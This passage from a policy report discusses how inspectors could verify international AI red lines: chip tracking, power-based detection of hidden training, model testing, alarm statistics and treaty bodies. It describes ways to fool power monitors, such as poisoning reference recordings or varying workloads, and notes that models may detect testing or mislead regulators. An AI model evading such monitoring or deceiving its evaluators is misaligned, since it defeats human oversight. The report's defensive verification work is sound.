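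| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't fit together | Coach staff to lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret plans, intercepted messages | Use ordinary counterintelligence | Exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features inside a chip would give the clearest view of what it is doing, because other methods rely on inference from outside. But these features are hard to trust. Individual researchers on small budgets have defeated them in leading companies' products, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese officials might also reasonably distrust a security feature designed by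 an American company.

Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, and rival governments could agree on one simple, public design for them. Each side would still worry that the devices were spying on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides scan the devices and take apart a random sample. For precise results, inspectors might need a device on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

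The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Developers publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might talk. But the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a large staff can keep a secret for years, at least when no inspectors can interview them. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the companies' research.

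Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious about the technology and think most of the methods in their survey need years of research. Physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and they think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

They also favour a method that would make cheating harder to do and easier to detect. Engineers could put chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check that nobody had added faster cables. Preventing cheating is especially useful if a cheater would gain a lasting lead.

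### Finding chips that nobody has declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

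Whether this is good enough depends on where negotiators set the limit. Four proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that finishing a secret run of 10²⁷ operations within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips. They would use about 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide that. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need just 20 chips, far too few for a satellite to find.

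Parshall proposes searching electricity grid data for AI chips. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households, day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when closed. Of 796 large buildings with detailed meter readings, only six had such steady demand. Utilities already do similar searches. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as 16 H100s.

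A cheat could instead put the chips behind the meter of a willing factory that already uses at least five times as much power as they do. Inspectors would then have to visit many possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios they would make about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make. A government could probably manage that on its own territory, but the United States seems much less likely to let a Chinese or international team read its electricity meters and make that many visits. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power away from the grid.

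Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for secret buildings. Tracking is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Older chips are difficult to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, fifty times as many as Parshall's 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners. But a government that wanted to cheat would do best to buy chips before signing, so counting should start before the negotiations finish.

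### Recognising a hidden training run

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to do this on a single Nvidia chip. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip was idle or doing permitted work, and a program then flagged any current that looked different. The program caught all 188 bursts of hidden training that counted towards the result, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

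At that false-alarm rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to trigger one together, as they would in a large training run. The rate is also unreliable, because it is based on a single false alarm.

Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recordings that inspectors would use to set the alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made the monitor miss the best-disguised training completely. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. They would need to supervise the recording process, then regularly run some disguised training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it.

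Monitoring a whole building would require fewer sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre whose power use rises and falls about once a second during training. In five-minute observations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator who varied the work in each cycle as much as possible could avoid detection up to 73 percent of the time. Over a full day, though, the method still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result, so monitoring can slow down even an operator who isn't caught.

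Researchers are working on two related problems:

- *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation could fit within a given power reading. Kimpson notes that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

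This is still far from a working inspection system. Kimpson's trial used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the results for whole buildings come from simulated data. The most useful next step would be a pilot in a real data centre, with a separate team trying to evade detection. A company could volunteer for one without waiting for a treaty.

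### Red lines that require testing the model

Inspectors would have to test a model to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, because a power meter can't show this. The developer would want to keep its model secret, and the inspectors would want to do the same with their questions. Some chips can already run a program that both sides have approved while hiding each side's data from the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the company was using. Tests of public products would miss models that a company keeps for itself.

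Even a secure test of the right model can give an unclear answer, because the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages, according to Scher and Thiergart. Jackson and colleagues say it is also an open question who should build and check the risk models that turn test scores into estimates of harm. Results are harder to trust, too, when a model detects signs that it is being tested.

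The last problem is worst for the ban on deception in the IDAIS statement, which says no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross the other lines. A model that broke this rule could also pass the test for it. A ban on self-improvement is hard to check because IDAIS would allow AI to improve itself with explicit human approval and assistance, so the same work on the same chips could be either allowed or banned. To tell which, inspectors would need to see research records and talk to staff.

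Hardware can still help by showing when a test is due. IDAIS wants developers to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. If a sensor detected a large unregistered run, inspectors could demand to test the resulting model before the company used it. The company would also have broken the registration rule, and that is much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

### How much to trust an alarm

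Suppose a monitor checks a rival's data centres once a week, and 2 percent of weeks contain a violation. The monitor catches 90 percent of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, it would catch 180 of the 200 violations and raise 490 false alarms in the 9,800 weeks without one. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 percent, would therefore be correct.

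A leader would get two or three false alarms a year and only about one real one. If she accused her rival publicly after every alarm, she would usually be wrong, so a leader who hesitates isn't necessarily weak or badly informed.

A second monitor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both monitors would catch 162 of the 200 violations, but there would be only about 25 weeks in which both raised a false alarm.

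| Evidence | Real alarms in 10,000 weeks | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two independent monitors agree | 162 | About 25 | 87% |
| Two monitors agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 162 | 245 | 40% |
| Two monitors that always give the same result | 180 | 490 | 27% |

When two sources report that a red line has been crossed, a leader should ask whether one mistake could have produced both reports before she treats one as confirming the other. Two power meters could easily be wrong for the same reason, since a fault in the electricity supply or a bad set of reference recordings would affect both. Similarly, a rumour that reaches her through two intelligence agencies may have come from the same informant. A power meter and a whistleblower are much less likely to share an error.

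If two monitors had to agree, they would miss 19 percent of violations instead of 10 percent. Improving the first monitor may be better. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 27 to 79 percent, while catching every violation would raise it only to 29 percent. If the one-day results that Kimpson and colleagues got in simulation held up in real data centres, a single alarm would be correct about 95 percent of the time.

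How a leader should respond to an alarm also depends on how much she already suspected her rival. In the assurance game, she should keep to the agreement only if the chance that the rival is honest is above 50 percent. If she initially saw a 2 percent chance that the rival was cheating, one alarm leaves a 73 percent chance that it is honest, so she should keep to the agreement. If she initially saw a 20 percent chance of cheating, the same alarm leaves only an 18 percent chance that the rival is honest, so she should race. Rivals who distrust each other therefore need monitors with very few false alarms, because a false alarm could end the agreement.

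A leader can respond to the alarm without abandoning the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site, use more intrusive methods, demand a temporary shutdown, and impose a partial penalty. The early steps cause little disruption and may produce the independent evidence that the alarm lacks. If the danger is urgent, the leader needn't wait for near-certainty. When the chance of a violation is 27 percent, a temporary shutdown is worthwhile if an unchecked violation would do more than about four times as much damage as the shutdown. But the rival is unlikely to accept that calculation if it comes only from her.

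### Who should judge an alarm

Britain's AI Security Institute and similar national bodies have the most experience of testing models. An international network has linked such institutes since 2024, though China was not among its founding members. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, but its job is to assess and report on the science. Governments could also create a new agency with the right to inspect.

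| Body | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI security institute | Models that companies submit, and perhaps its own country's intelligence | Answers to a government with a stake in the result | Fast once it has the model |
| Network of institutes | Whatever its members can get and are allowed to share | Better, because several governments would have to agree | Slower, because members must coordinate |
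| UN scientific panel | Mostly published research, with no right to inspect | High, but the panel doesn't investigate individual companies | Slow; it reports yearly, though it commented on the July break-in after about two months |
| New agency | Whatever its treaty grants | Depends on who appoints and pays its staff | Potentially fast, after years of setting up |

A national institute is the obvious choice to judge whether a company has crossed a red line in domestic law, but a rival government won't accept the institute's verdict on companies from the institute's own country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a domestic regulator needs from hardware and what a treaty body needs. A regulator can order a company in its own country to hand over records, while foreign inspectors have only the rights a treaty gives them.

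The network could have several institutes test the same model. But if they all used the same questions, they would probably make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. Common standards do make results easier to compare, so it may be best for the institutes to agree on the threshold but each design part of their own test.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit, describes what a new agency might do. Its technical body would coordinate re-runs of declared work, and other checks would include cameras and on-site inspectors. Countries would have a reason to cooperate because they could keep using their AI chips as long as inspectors could verify that the use was safe.

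Baker and colleagues expect countries to worry less about a third party stealing their secrets than about a rival doing so. But a new agency would take longer to set up and would have no spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. It also refers serious cases to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block a response. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, a response could be blocked even when the agency had judged an alarm correctly.

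None of these bodies could do the whole job today. The UN panel is best suited to help define in advance what counts as crossing a red line, because it has time and doesn't have a company to protect. Institutes from rival countries could then test models separately. While a permanent agency was being negotiated, the United States and China would probably have to inspect each other directly for hidden chips and training runs, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

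### When to lift a restriction

Leaders will be more willing to stop if they know how to start again. A shutdown triggered by a single alarm could end automatically after a few weeks unless independent evidence confirmed the violation. A rival asked to shut down would then risk less by agreeing, and inspectors would have a reason to work quickly.

A long-term limit on training is harder to end well. Finke studied treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending once its purpose was achieved. The table shows Finke's grades for seven kinds of rule for relaxing an AI limit, based on how well each would track the real danger, how easily the parties could check it, and how much freedom it would leave them.

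| Rule for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Any state may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
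| A new body proposes the rule later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Progress on safety is the best measure of whether the danger has passed, but a test of progress can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, without anyone getting harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If negotiators had tied a limit to the private test, the limit would have been lifted too early. Relying on a lack of incidents is also risky, because models may be causing no harm only because the limit is working. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

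Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

This plan is weak because the limit expires if the parties do nothing. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait, and companies could stockpile chips for the day the limit expired. The snapback mechanism for Iran made the penalty the default, and an AI limit could similarly stay in force until the parties agreed to relax it. Fewer governments might sign on those terms, but those that did would still have the right to withdraw, and they would have to do so openly.

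Finke envisages raising the limit in several steps instead of removing it all at once. This would also suit monitoring, because inspectors could test the models allowed at each step before the parties agreed to the next.
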